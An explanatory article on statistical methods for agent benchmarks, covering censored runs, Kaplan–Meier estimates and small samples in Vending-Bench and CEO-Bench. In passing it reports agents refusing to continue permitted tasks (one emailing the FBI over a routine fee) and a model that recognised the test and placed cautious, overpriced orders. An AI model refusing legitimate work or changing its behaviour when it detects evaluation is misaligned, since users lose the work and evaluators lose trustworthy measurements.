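# Censored runs and small samples in estimating how long AI agents last before failing

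## Why a stopped run is not a failure time

Tests of long-running AI agents measure how long an agent can keep a job going before it fails. The agent is a language model that calls software tools in a loop, and the job is often to run a simulated business, such as a vending machine or a software company. The statistics for these tests come from survival analysis, the study of the time until an event happens. *Censoring in Clinical Trials* (Prinja, Gupta and Verma, 2010) traces the field back to John Graunt's bills of mortality in London. Engineers now use the same mathematics for machine parts. Agent tests need it because many runs end before the agent has failed.

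One such run comes from *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), which put language models in charge of a fictional subscription-software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million in cash and no customers. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the simulation ends early. On day 469 of the best run by Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, the agent was writing code to forecast its cash over the remaining weeks under different assumptions about customer losses. The company still had customers in the final week, and it had $12.63 million in the bank when the run reached the 500-day limit.

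This run stopped before the agent went bankrupt, so it shows only that the agent would have lasted more than 500 days on this attempt. Bankruptcy might have come on day 501 or on day 5,000. It would be a mistake to record 500 as a failure time or to leave the run out.

### Terms and formulas

A *run* is one complete attempt by an agent at a task or simulation, from start to stop. The *failure event* is the occurrence whose time the analyst wants to measure. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, leaves it to the engineer and the customer to define what counts as a failure, and the choice matters a good deal for agents. Chen and colleagues use bankruptcy. By that standard the best runs of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol both survived all 500 days. But Claude Opus 4.8's company dropped to zero customers partway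 through, and GPT-5.6 Sol's had none left by day 420. An analyst who took the loss of the last customer as the failure event would record two failures where Chen and colleagues have two survivors. (Both companies finished with more cash than they started with, so it is arguable whether either one failed in any useful sense.)

The *survival function* S(t) is the probability that a run has not failed by time t. It starts at 1 and never rises. The *hazard* is the rate of failure at time t among runs that have not yet failed. NIST compares it to a speedometer reading, since it describes one instant and may be different at the next. Suppose 10 of 100 runs fail on the first day and 9 of the remaining 90 fail on the second. Fewer runs fail on the second day, but the hazard is 10% a day on both.

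Analysts summarize S(t) with several figures. The *median survival time* is the time at which S(t) reaches one half. The *mean* is the average failure time if every run continued until it failed, and it equals the whole area under S(t). Analysts often can't observe the whole area, so they also use the *restricted mean survival time*, which is the average time survived up to a stated limit and equals the area under S(t) up to that limit. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this figure for episodes that last at most 20 steps.

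The simplest model has a constant hazard. If the mean failure time is θ (theta), the hazard is 1/θ at every moment, and

S(t) = exp(−t/θ).

Setting S(t) to one half and solving for t gives the *half-life*, the time by which half of runs fail:

half-life = θ ln 2 ≈ 0.693 θ.

An agent with a mean of 1,000 days thus has a half-life of about 693 days. The mean is longer than the half-life because a minority of runs last a very long time and pull the average up.

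Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this model to agents, measuring time by how long a human would need for the same work. He points out that under a constant hazard, the half-life is also the median *remaining* life from any starting point. An agent that has survived 400 days has the same prospects as one that has just started. No other survival curve has this property. If the hazard changes over time, a run still has a median survival time, but we can't reliably use it to predict what happens after that point.

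Researchers disagree about whether real agents have a constant hazard. According to Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord has since concluded that the hazard probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao argues that curves of success against task length cannot establish this, because a mix of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant hazard, can produce the same declining pattern. The calculations below assume a constant hazard because it makes the arithmetic exact, and the errors would have the same direction without that assumption.

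### Recording a run that did not fail

A *cutoff* is a limit that ends a run from outside. A run that stops before the failure event is *right-censored*: its failure time lies somewhere to the right of the stopping time on the time axis, and nobody knows where. The usual way to store such data, which Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, set out for patient registries, is to give each case two entries: the time observed, and a status that marks whether that time ended in the event or in censoring. GPT-5.6 Sol's three runs in CEO-Bench would look like this, since one reached the end and the other two went bankrupt around day 190:

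- (500, censored)
- (about 190, failed)
- (about 190, failed)

The *exposure* is the total time observed over all runs, both failed and censored, which here is about 880 days. The status column is easy to leave out because a table of "days survived" looks complete without it. But without that column, a reader can't tell a company that collapsed on day 500 from one that was doing well when the simulation stopped.

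Cutoffs in agent tests come in three kinds, and they leave different patterns in the data.

**A fixed calendar** stops every surviving run at the same simulated time. CEO-Bench and Vending-Bench 2 both work this way. Vending-Bench 2 simulates a vending machine for one year, according to *AutoVend* (2026), a later benchmark of the same type. NIST calls data from such a test Type I censored, meaning that the tester fixes the length of the test in advance and the number of failures is left to chance. Sometimes part of a run can fail while the run continues. In *CEO Arena* (2026), several simulated companies compete in one market. All 53 runs reached day 500, but individual companies could go bankrupt along the way, so the pairs have to describe companies rather than runs.

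**A cap on messages or tokens** (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) stops a run after a set amount of activity. The original *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) stopped each run at 2,000 messages. If survival is measured in messages, every run that reaches the cap has the same censoring time, as with a limit on simulated days when survival is measured in days. But if survival is measured in simulated days under a message cap, the censoring times vary because agents use different numbers of messages per day. An agent that uses more messages per day gets fewer days in which to show that it can last.

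**A spending limit** stops a run when its bill reaches a set sum. The day it stops depends on the model's price and how much the model writes. The best 500-day runs in CEO-Bench cost $67 in API fees (what the developer charges for use of the model) for Gemini 3.5 Flash, $265 for Claude Fable 5 and $348 for Claude Opus 4.8. If spending were even over the 500 days, a hypothetical $100 limit would have stopped Claude Fable 5's run around day 188 and Claude Opus 4.8's around day 143, while Gemini 3.5 Flash would have finished (own calculation: 500 × 100 ÷ cost). Outside the agent field, *Too much information*, a study of programs that search for solutions to logical formulas, treats unfinished searches as censored because the experimenters did not have enough computing time to wait for every solution.

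### What the two shortcuts do to the average

An analyst with both failed and censored runs may count each cutoff as a failure, or drop the censored runs and average the rest. Alligon and colleagues warn that both shortcuts underestimate survival. The size of the error is easy to calculate for a constant hazard. This example uses an agent with a true mean of 1,000 days and a test that stops at day 500. The figures are our own calculations from the formulas above.

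The share of runs that reach the cutoff is exp(−500/1,000) = 0.607, so about 61% are censored and 39% fail.

*Counting cutoffs as failures.* Each run now contributes its failure time or 500, whichever is smaller. The average of these is the area under S(t) from 0 to 500, which for a cutoff C is

θ × (1 − exp(−C/θ)) = 1,000 × (1 − 0.6065) ≈ 393 days.

*Dropping the censored runs.* The figure of 393 is itself a weighted average of two groups. The 60.65% of runs that reached the cutoff contributed 500 days each, or 303.3 days to the overall average. The other 39.35% must supply the remaining 90.2 days, so their own average is

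90.2 ÷ 0.3935 ≈ 229 days.

The true value is 1,000. Dropping the censored runs is the worse of the two methods because it removes the runs that lasted longest, and the remaining runs cannot average more than the cutoff.

Both errors shrink as the cutoff moves out, but slowly. The table repeats the calculation for the same agent with other cutoffs.

| Cutoff (days) | Runs that reach it | Average with cutoffs as failures | Average without censored runs |
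|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 78% | 221 | 120 |
| 500 | 61% | 393 | 229 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 632 | 418 |
| 2,000 | 14% | 865 | 687 |

Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate and each run is stopped at twice the agent's mean life. Counting the stopped runs as failures still underestimates the mean life by 14% on average, and dropping them underestimates it by 31%.

Counting cutoffs as failures or dropping censored runs also distorts comparisons between agents. Suppose a new model has a true mean of 5,000 days, five times the old model's. In the same 500-day test, counting cutoffs as failures gives estimated means of 476 days for the new model and 393 for the old. Dropping the censored runs gives 246 and 229, a difference of only 17 days. This difference is small because a very reliable agent's few failures are spread almost evenly over the test, so they average about half the test's length whatever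 the agent's true mean.

The first shortcut's figure of 393 days is the restricted mean survival time up to day 500, and an analyst can correctly report it under that name. It is a mistake to read it as the agent's typical lifetime. The name also applies only when every run has the same time limit. If a message cap stops some runs at day 80 and others at day 200, the plain average of the stopping times is no longer the restricted mean for any single limit.

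Dividing total exposure by the number of failures gives the right answer from the same data. The average run supplies 393.5 days of exposure and 0.3935 failures, which gives 1,000 days. Censored runs add to the exposure but not to the failure count. This method works when the hazard is constant. The Kaplan–Meier method, which estimates S(t) as a step function, also uses the censored runs but doesn't assume any particular curve.

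### More runs do not remove the bias

The shortcuts give 393 and 229 even with infinitely many runs, so small samples do not cause these errors. Most agent tests do make only a handful of runs, though. Chen and colleagues made three per model. Backlund and Petersson made five, and most of theirs took 5 to 10 hours and about 25 million tokens.

Extra runs reduce sampling error, the scatter that comes from which runs happened to fail early. With the 1,000-day agent and the 500-day cutoff, the average that counts cutoffs as failures has a standard error of about 72 days for five runs and about 7 days for 500 runs (own calculation: the 160-day standard deviation of a single run's result, divided by the square root of the number of runs). The larger test would therefore give an estimate of 393 days, give or take 7, which looks more trustworthy but is still more than 600 days too low.

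Alligon and colleagues found the same bias in a simulation where the risk of the event rises over time instead of staying constant. They generated 1,000 cases, using a design that censors about 31% of cases on average. The true median was 25. The Kaplan–Meier estimate was 25.09, while dropping the censored cases gave 22.06. The bias is milder than in the 500-day example, partly because there was less censoring and partly because the censoring times were random, so some long event times were still observed, whereas a fixed end date excludes every event after it.

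Treating censoring correctly does not solve the problem of small samples. NIST treats censoring and lack of failures as separate problems, and notes that precision depends on how many failures a test observes rather than how many units it includes. It considers a test in which 5 of 10 units fail more informative than one in which 2 of 1,000 do. Tests of agents can produce no failures at all. If the 1,000-day agent gets three runs of 500 days, there is a 22% chance that none of them fails (own calculation: 0.6065 cubed). Dropping censored runs would then leave nothing to average, and dividing exposure by failures would mean dividing by zero. The data would still put a lower limit on how long the agent lasts, but would not give an estimate of its half-life.

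All of this assumes that runs stopped at a given time had the same later risk of failing as the runs that continued. Piovani, Nikolopoulos and Bonovas (2021) call this the assumption of independent censoring in *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions*. If the stopped runs had a different risk, the censoring is *informative*, and even the Kaplan–Meier estimate can be biased.

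## Vending-Bench: runs stopped by a message cap

Vending-Bench is a test in which a language model runs a simulated vending machine. Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs published it in February 2025, and the models they ranked are now several generations old, but the design is still instructive. They capped the number of messages in each run but reported survival in simulated days, so the cutoff could fall on a different day in every run. The Kaplan–Meier method is meant for data with cutoffs that vary in this way.

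The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine. It searches the web for wholesalers and emails them orders, and OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies. A sub-agent does the jobs that would need a person on site, such as filling the machine and collecting the cash. A formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, product range, weather and calendar. The agent's context holds only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can save notes elsewhere and look them up. Its score is its net worth at the end, which counts cash, money still in the machine and unsold stock at wholesale prices.

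Each model's five runs ended at the cap of 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the daily fee for 10 days in a row.

Backlund and Petersson found that most failures began the same way. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and that morning the agent told the sub-agent to fill the machine. The goods often came later in the day, so the sub-agent reported an error. A person would have checked again in the afternoon, but the agents tended to get sidetracked by the error, and few went back to selling.

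### Days until sales stop

Backlund and Petersson measured how long each agent kept going by the day its sales stopped, and also gave that day as a percentage of the whole run. The last column below is this report's estimate of how long the average run lasted, calculated by dividing that day by the percentage.

| Agent | Days until sales stop | Share of run | Implied length of run (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
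| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 82.2% | 124 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 80.3% | 107 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 73.2% | 97 |
| Human | 67 | 100.0% | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50.3% | 129 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 55.7% | 90 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 43.8% | 80 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 15.8% | 158 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 42.4% | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 12.9% | 62 |

The division works only if the percentage is one average divided by another, rather than an average of five separate percentages. The figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini suggest that it is one average divided by another. Each model had at least one run that sold nothing. If that run counted as 0%, the average of five separate percentages could be at most 80%, and both models are above that.

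The human's 67 comes from a single five-hour session, whereas the models' figures are averages. The person, who had no prior knowledge of the task, played the agent's part through a chat interface and was still selling on day 67, when the session ended. In the two-entry format for survival data, this result is (67, censored). The table puts the person fourth, behind GPT-4o mini, but the data only show that this person could keep selling for at least 67 days. A fairer comparison would use the share of each model's runs that were still selling on day 67, which can't be calculated from the averages.

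The models' figures probably mix failures with censored values too. An average below 100% requires only one run in five to stagnate, although Backlund and Petersson conclude from the percentages that all models eventually stagnate on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's five runs averaged 124 days, or about 620 simulated days in total. Sales had not yet stopped on about 510 of them, which leaves about 110 days after the last sale (own calculation). The shortest run accounts for about 18 of these days if, as seems likely, it was the run that sold nothing. The second-shortest run also went wrong, because the agent blamed the machine's location for its poor sales and began looking into permits for a new site. These two runs could account for all 110 days, in which case the other three were still selling when they reached the cap, but all five may instead have stagnated. Backlund and Petersson plot the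 runs of their two best models as separate lines, but they don't list when and why each run stopped.

Even a run with a clear last sale can be hard to classify. In one Gemini 2.0 Flash run, the agent declared at message 245 that its business had failed and it could not continue. More than 800 messages later, it worked out that its goods had arrived, had the machine filled and made some sales. A cap of 1,000 messages would have made this run look like a permanent failure. An analyst can avoid this problem by setting a rule in advance, such as counting a run as failed after 30 days without a sale. Under that rule, a run that reaches the cap 10 days after its last sale is censored, because nobody knows whether sales would have resumed.

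### How one cap becomes many cutoffs

In Vending-Bench, time moves when the agent uses a tool. Depending on the tool, the clock advances by 5 minutes, 25 minutes, 75 minutes or 5 hours, and one tool skips to the next morning. An agent that checks its stock, emails two suppliers and questions its sub-agent may spend dozens of messages on a single day, while one that only waits spends very few. The day on which the cap falls is therefore

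cutoff day = 2,000 ÷ average messages per day.

| Messages per day | Day on which the cap falls |
|---|---|
| 9 | 222 |
| 20 | 100 |
| 40 | 50 |
| 60 | 33 |

The first and last rows are close to real cases. The longest-lasting agent, o3-mini, reached day 222, averaging 9 messages a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run used 1,076 messages in about 18 days, or roughly 60 a day (own calculations).

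A run can be cut off late even when the business is not healthy. According to Backlund and Petersson, o3-mini sometimes just waited for the next day, without restocking or emailing suppliers. Waiting uses few messages, so it delayed the cutoff.

An agent can also do the opposite and use up its messages while the calendar hardly moves. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent began describing its tool calls in text instead of making them. For about 1,300 messages, until the run ended, it repeatedly wrote that it would move to the next day but didn't call the tool to do so. The failure takes up most of the run when measured in messages, but almost none of it when measured in days.

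The cap also affects any graph plotted against simulated days. Backlund and Petersson observe that all models seem to use tools much less after about day 120. To get past day 120 under the cap, a run must have averaged fewer than 17 messages a day (2,000 ÷ 120, own calculation). The busiest runs have already stopped by then, so the average would fall even if no agent had changed its behavior. Backlund and Petersson attribute the decline for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini mostly to the shrinking number of runs still going. They add that o3-mini also had long spells of very low activity, so some of its decline was real.

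An analyst could avoid the mismatch by measuring survival in messages, the same unit as the cap. The better unit depends on the question. Days suit a business owner who wants to know how long the machine will stay stocked, while messages or tokens suit a researcher who wants to know whether a model loses track of its task as its history grows. Agents can rank differently in days than in messages, so reports should give the units of both the survival figure and the cutoff.

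### The run that ended at message 1,076

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run is the hardest to classify. The agent tried to stock goods that had not yet arrived, and it mistook 10 days without sales for the failure condition. It looked for a support team that did not exist, then announced that the business was closed. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. At message 391 it refused to continue, and it was still refusing several hundred messages later.

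The run ended at message 1,076, before the 2,000-message cap, and the bankruptcy rule doesn't explain the early end either. At message 411 the agent listed $476 as its remaining money, and the lowest final net worth among Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs was also $476. That would have paid the daily fee for another 238 days (own calculation). Backlund and Petersson give no reason for the early end. A software fault, a manual stop or an unreported stopping rule could explain it. The worst run of Gemini 1.5 Flash also finished with exactly $476, which may be a coincidence.

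How much the missing reason matters depends on the failure event. If the event is bankruptcy, this run is censored at about day 18, and the analyst would need to know why it stopped, because a stop related to the agent's breakdown would be informative censoring. If the event is the agent giving up, the run failed before it was stopped, so the reason for the stop doesn't matter. The last sale is an awkward failure event here because the run had no sales. An analyst could record a failure on day 0, or could leave the run out and lose the worst result in the set.

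Bankruptcies are also hard to count. Backlund and Petersson write that all models had runs that went bankrupt, yet the lowest final net worth for any model was $157.25. Both can be true if an agent ran out of cash while it still held unsold stock. But an agent that bought nothing could pay the fee for 250 days, longer than any run lasted, so the message cap would have stopped it before it ran out of money.

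### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

*Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier, 1958) gives a method for data with staggered cutoffs. The method breaks survival into short steps and uses each run in every step in which it was observed.

Let t₁, t₂ and so on be the times at which failures occurred, in order. To survive past t₂, a run must first survive past t₁ and then, having done so, survive past t₂ as well. The probability of surviving both is the product of the two:

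S(t₂) = P(survive past t₁) × P(survive past t₂, given survival past t₁).

Each later failure time adds one more factor. So the task is to estimate the factors.

Suppose n runs are still under observation just before a failure time, and d of them fail at that time. These n runs are the ones *at risk*. If each has the same probability h of failing at this point, the probability of seeing d failures is proportional to

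hᵈ × (1 − h)ⁿ⁻ᵈ.

The best estimate of h is the value that makes this as large as possible. Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives

d/h − (n − d)/(1 − h) = 0,

and the solution is h = d/n. This is simply the share of runs at risk that failed, so the share that survived is 1 − d/n. Multiplying these shares over all failure times up to t gives the *product-limit formula*:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … 

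Censored runs count toward n but never toward d. A run that was cut off on day 60 is among the runs at risk at every failure before day 60 and drops out of the count afterwards. If a failure and a cutoff fall on the same day, the usual convention is to count the censored run as still at risk for that failure. The estimate stays flat between failures. With no censoring, the formula reduces to the share of runs that lasted beyond t.

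The real stopping days are not available, so the following five runs are invented to resemble Vending-Bench runs under its message cap. Three failed, on days 18, 102 and 140. The cap stopped the other two on days 60 and 222, while the agents were still selling.

| Day | Event | Runs at risk | Share that survived | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | failure | 5 | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| 60 | cutoff | 4 | – | 0.80 |
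| 102 | failure | 3 | 2/3 | 0.53 |
| 140 | failure | 2 | 1/2 | 0.27 |
| 222 | cutoff | 1 | – | 0.27 |

The failure on day 18 lowers the estimate by 0.20, while the failures on days 102 and 140 each lower it by 0.27. The later drops are larger because the run that stopped on day 60 was censored. Each run starts with a weight of 0.20. When a run is censored, the method in effect divides its weight equally among the runs still going, on the assumption that it would have fared as they did. Three runs were still going after day 60, so each one's weight rose from 0.20 to 0.27.

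The median survival time is the first day on which S(t) is at or below one half, here day 140. Both shortcuts give lower figures. Dropping the censored runs leaves failures at 18, 102 and 140 days, with a median of 102. Counting the cutoffs as failures gives a mean of 108 days (542 ÷ 5) and a median of 102, so this estimate is lower whichever average is used.

If the hazard is constant, the same data, with three failures in 542 days of total exposure, give a mean of 181 days and a half-life of 125 days. The Kaplan–Meier curve doesn't extend past the last observation. It stays at 0.27 from day 140 until it ends at day 222. Because it never reaches zero, we can't use it to estimate the full mean, only a mean restricted to some limit such as day 222.

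A median from five runs is also fragile. Here it depends on when the run stopped on day 60 would have failed. The Kaplan–Meier method corrects for censoring but doesn't show when that would have been. If the run had continued and failed before day 102, the median would be 102. If it had failed between days 102 and 140, the median would be that day, and if it had lasted past day 140, the median would be 140. The Kaplan–Meier median is 140, the top of this range, because S(t) is still 0.53 after the failure on day 102, just above one half.

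### Does a full memory explain the last sale?

Backlund and Petersson also used their survival figures to test whether sales stop because the agent's history has grown too long, since language models often do worse with longer inputs. If so, agents should decline while the 30,000-token window is filling up, rather than long after it is full. Across nine models, the correlation between the average day sales stopped and the average day the window became full was 0.167, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. They concluded that growing input length could not be the whole explanation.

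Nine points are too few to pin down a correlation. The standard method, Fisher's transformation, converts the correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) = 0.169,

which has a standard error of about 1/√(9 − 3) = 0.408. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95% interval of about −0.56 to 0.75 (own calculation). The data are compatible with a strong positive relationship, with a moderately strong negative one, and with none. Even this interval is probably too narrow. It treats the nine models as independent, but they come from only three developers, and it ignores the uncertainty in each average.

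Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 but did not fill its window until day 111, has a very large effect on the result. Without it, the correlation among the other eight models is about 0.81, with an interval of roughly 0.25 to 0.96 (own calculation). Its row is also doubtful because it probably comes from a single run. Its mean and minimum net worth are both $273.70, and its mean and minimum sales are both 118 units, which five runs would produce only if they all had the same net worth and sales.

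The message cap can produce a positive correlation even if memory has no effect on sales, so the figure of 0.81 doesn't show that a full memory makes agents fail. An agent that writes more each day fills its window and reaches the cap in fewer days, so its last sale can't come as late. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, filled its window after 9 days on average, and its runs lasted only about 35 days.

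Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its window was full, and o3-mini's 34 days after. The input had already reached its maximum length, so growth in the input can't explain why sales stopped when they did. This argument is weaker for Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Flash, where the gap was 6 days or less. Backlund and Petersson also ran GPT-4o mini with windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. Performance declined even with the smallest window, and agents with more memory did worse than those with less. This suggests that input length matters somewhat but isn't the only cause, though the evidence is again limited to five runs per setting.

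With a record of each run, an analyst could test the idea without the correlation by counting the failures before and after the window filled and dividing each count by the exposure in that period. Censored runs would add to the exposure up to the point where they stopped. If a full window makes failure more likely, the failure rate should be higher after the window fills.

### Vending-Bench 2: a fixed year

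Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, released in November 2025, drops the message cap and gives every agent one simulated year. The agent still begins with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee, and a run ends early only if the fee goes unpaid for more than 10 days in a row. The business is harder to run because suppliers may overcharge, switch the goods or close down, deliveries may be late, and customers can demand refunds. The score is now just the bank balance at the end of the year.

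A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or about 8 to 16 a day. The old cap of 2,000 would have stopped these runs between day 122 and day 243, depending on how many messages the agent sent per day (own calculation). When runs are cut off only at day 365 and bankruptcy counts as failure, the Kaplan–Meier estimate at the end of the year is the share of runs that reached day 365.

The longer test also gives an idle agent time to fail. The fee adds up to $730 over the year, more than the starting money, so an agent that does nothing runs out of cash after 250 days and is out of the simulation by about day 261 (own calculation). In the first version, the message cap would usually have ended the run before that.

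Scores have risen considerably. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard with an average of $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. By mid-November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed it with $16,484, according to the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The research organization Epoch AI cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in a year, about four times Gemini's score. The human result in the first version, by contrast, came from a real person's session.

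These averages don't measure how long the agents last. Andon Labs reports that the best models use tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of decline, so their runs are probably censored at day 365. Lower down the table, a low balance could mean that the agent failed or that it survived and earned little. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628. According to an Andon Labs post relayed by 新智元, the model recognized the test, placed only small orders and paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods. An average near $9,600 could come from five cautious runs that all finished the year, or from a few very profitable runs and some bankruptcies.

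Grok 4.3's average final balance was $35, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). If balances can't go below zero, no run ended with more than the total left across all runs, about $200, so every run lost more than half of its starting cash. Some runs may well have ended in bankruptcy, but an average balance doesn't show how many did or on what day.

The number of runs per model is still small, and it isn't entirely clear. Andon Labs describes the leaderboard as an average of five runs, but its September 2026 post reports six runs for each of three new models. A chart in that post shows GPT-6 Astra with the same $15,515 as on the leaderboard, but Andon Labs labels the chart an average of six. Cost is one likely reason for the small number of runs. A one-year run costs $104 in API fees with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6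 Astra. A hundred runs of GPT-6 Astra would cost about $81,000 (own calculation).

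## CEO-Bench: three runs per model over 500 simulated days

CEO-Bench stops every surviving company on day 500, so it doesn't have the scattered cutoffs of the original Vending-Bench. This makes the Kaplan–Meier estimate easy to calculate. The main problem is that each model has only three runs, which makes every estimate very uncertain.

The agent manages its company, NovaMind, by writing Python code. It has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising and negotiating with large customers, and it can search a database of 19 tables. It may take as many turns as it likes before moving on to the next simulated week. Chen and colleagues found that the open-source agent programs they tried did not manage the model's context reliably over 500 days, so they wrote their own. At the start of each week, their program clears the action history and keeps only the instructions and a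 memory file that the agent can edit.

Companies can run out of money because advertising and product development use up cash immediately, while the customers they bring in may not pay for weeks. The agent can't directly see how satisfied its customers are or how much they would pay, and competitors keep raising the quality that customers expect. Fixed rules and some randomness determine whether each customer subscribes.

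All runs use the same random seed, 42, which sets the starting point for the simulator's random numbers. Each part of the simulator draws a separate sequence, so agents that keep paying for market research, for example, discover new customer groups in the same order in every run. Because a model's three runs share much of their randomness, they mostly show how much its choices vary within one simulated market.

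The results have changed between editions of the paper. An early edition lists 10 models. The Decoder's article on the June 2026 results, *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, reports 14 models and a best run of $47.15 million for Claude Fable 5. The July edition covers 16 models with three runs each, and Claude Fable 5's best run there is $12.63 million. Of the 48 runs in the July edition, 25 went bankrupt and 23 reached day 500 (our count from the results table). The figures below are from the July edition unless the text mentions the early edition.

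### Recovering the failure days

For each model, the results table gives the number of bankruptcies, the longest survival, and the mean and standard deviation of survival days, counting a run that reached the end as 500 days. It doesn't list the day each run failed, but with only three runs per model, these figures are often enough to work out the individual days.

Claude Opus 4.8 had one bankruptcy and a mean of 378.0 days, so its three runs lasted 1,134 days in total. Two of them lasted 500 days each, which leaves the day of the bankruptcy:

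3 × 378.0 − 2 × 500 = 134.

Rounding in the published mean changes the total by at most 0.15 days, so the answer is exact if the simulator counts whole days. The same calculation puts Claude Fable 5's one bankruptcy on day 385.

With two bankruptcies, the mean gives only the sum of the two failure days, and the analyst needs the standard deviation to separate them. GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had a mean of 376.7 days and a standard deviation of 105.6. The total is 1,130 days and one run lasted 500, so the failure days a and b add up to 630. The standard deviation gives the sum of their squares:

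a² + b² = 3 × (105.6² + 376.7²) − 500² ≈ 209,100.

The difference between a and b then follows from

(a − b)² = 2(a² + b²) − (a + b)² ≈ 21,300,

so the two days are about 146 apart. The failures came on days 242 and 388.

These formulas apply when the standard deviation is calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of runs, as in the July table. Many programs divide by one less than the number of runs. For runs of 134, 500 and 500 days, the first method gives 172.5 days and the second gives 211.3.

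GPT-5.6 Sol's two failure days add up to about 382. Its published standard deviation is close to the lowest possible for that sum, so the two days must be close together. But a gap of several days would barely change the standard deviation, so we can only say that both failures came near day 191. Chen and colleagues also put them around day 190 in the paper's text. The failure days for the other three models come from arithmetic alone, but readers could confirm them in Chen and colleagues' online viewer, which has the full record of each run.

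| Model | Mean survival (days) | Failure days | Runs censored at day 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 461.7 | 385 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 378.0 | 134 | 2 |
| GLM 5.2 | 376.7 | 242, 388 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 294 | about 191, twice | 1 |

(Failure days are our own calculations.)

If all three runs failed, the longest survival replaces 500 as the known value. In the early edition, GLM 5.1 went bankrupt in all three runs, with a longest run of 324 days, a mean of 214.7 and a standard deviation of 91.1. The only whole-number run lengths that fit these figures are 101, 219 and 324 days (own calculation).

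Recovering failure days from published averages requires a correct table, and some rows of the early table contain figures that can't all be right. For Gemini 3 Flash, it gives a longest run of 226 days, a mean of 154.0 and a standard deviation of 37.0. The other two runs must then total 236 days, which makes the standard deviation at least 50.9, its value if both runs were the same length. The rows for Kimi K2.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro have the same problem (own calculations). Anyone who uses this method should check that the figures in each row are possible.

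### The curve and the average up to day 500

When no run is censored before day 500, the number at risk at each failure is simply the number that survived the previous one, and the factors in the Kaplan–Meier formula cancel. For GLM 5.2,

S(500) = 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

For any day up to 500, the analyst can calculate the share of a model's runs that have survived by counting the surviving runs and dividing by three.

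This shortcut fails if a run stops early for another reason. The Decoder reported that one of Claude Fable 5's runs in the June results ended because the model refused to continue. If the company still had money, that run was censored before day 500, and the analyst would have to multiply the factors one by one. The refusal might also have been related to how the company was doing, which would make the censoring informative.

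The table's "mean survival days" is a valid restricted mean survival time up to day 500. Claude Opus 4.8's estimated curve stays at 1 for 134 days and at 2/3 for the remaining 366, so the area under it is

134 × 1 + 366 × 2/3 = 378,

which is the published mean. The figure is not a mean time to failure, because that also depends on what would have happened after day 500. If both surviving companies had gone bankrupt on day 501, the mean time to failure would be 379 days. If both had lasted 5,000 days, it would be 3,378 (own calculations).

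Two models with nearly the same restricted mean can have quite different survival curves. The restricted means of Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2 differ by little more than a day. One of Claude Opus 4.8's companies failed early, but the other two were alive at the end. All three of GLM 5.2's companies were still going on day 241, but only one was alive at the end. With a limit of 200 days instead of 500, the restricted means would be 178 days for Claude Opus 4.8 and 200 for GLM 5.2 (own calculation). Beyond day 500, Claude Opus 4.8 might well have pulled ahead, since it had more companies left. Because the limit can change the comparison, an analyst should choose it before seeing the results.

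Three models in the July table have a mean survival of "500.0 ± 0.0" days. The spread is zero because all three of each model's runs reached the cutoff and were recorded as 500, not because the estimate is precise. The true failure times are unknown and could differ by thousands of days. In the early edition, Claude Opus 4.8 also had 500.0 ± 0.0, but in July one of its three runs failed on day 134. Chen and colleagues may have changed the simulator between the two editions, so we can't just combine the six runs. But a model with a 5/6 chance of surviving each run would get through three runs without a failure 58% of the time (own calculation).

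### Intervals for the share that survives

Two of Claude Opus 4.8's three runs survived all 500 days, so its estimated S(500) is 0.67. Several methods can produce a 95% confidence interval for this estimate. A method has correct *coverage* if, over many repetitions of the test, at least 95% of its intervals contain the true value.

Greenwood's formula is the usual starting point. It estimates the variance of S(t) as

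S(t)² × Σ dᵢ / (nᵢ(nᵢ − dᵢ)),

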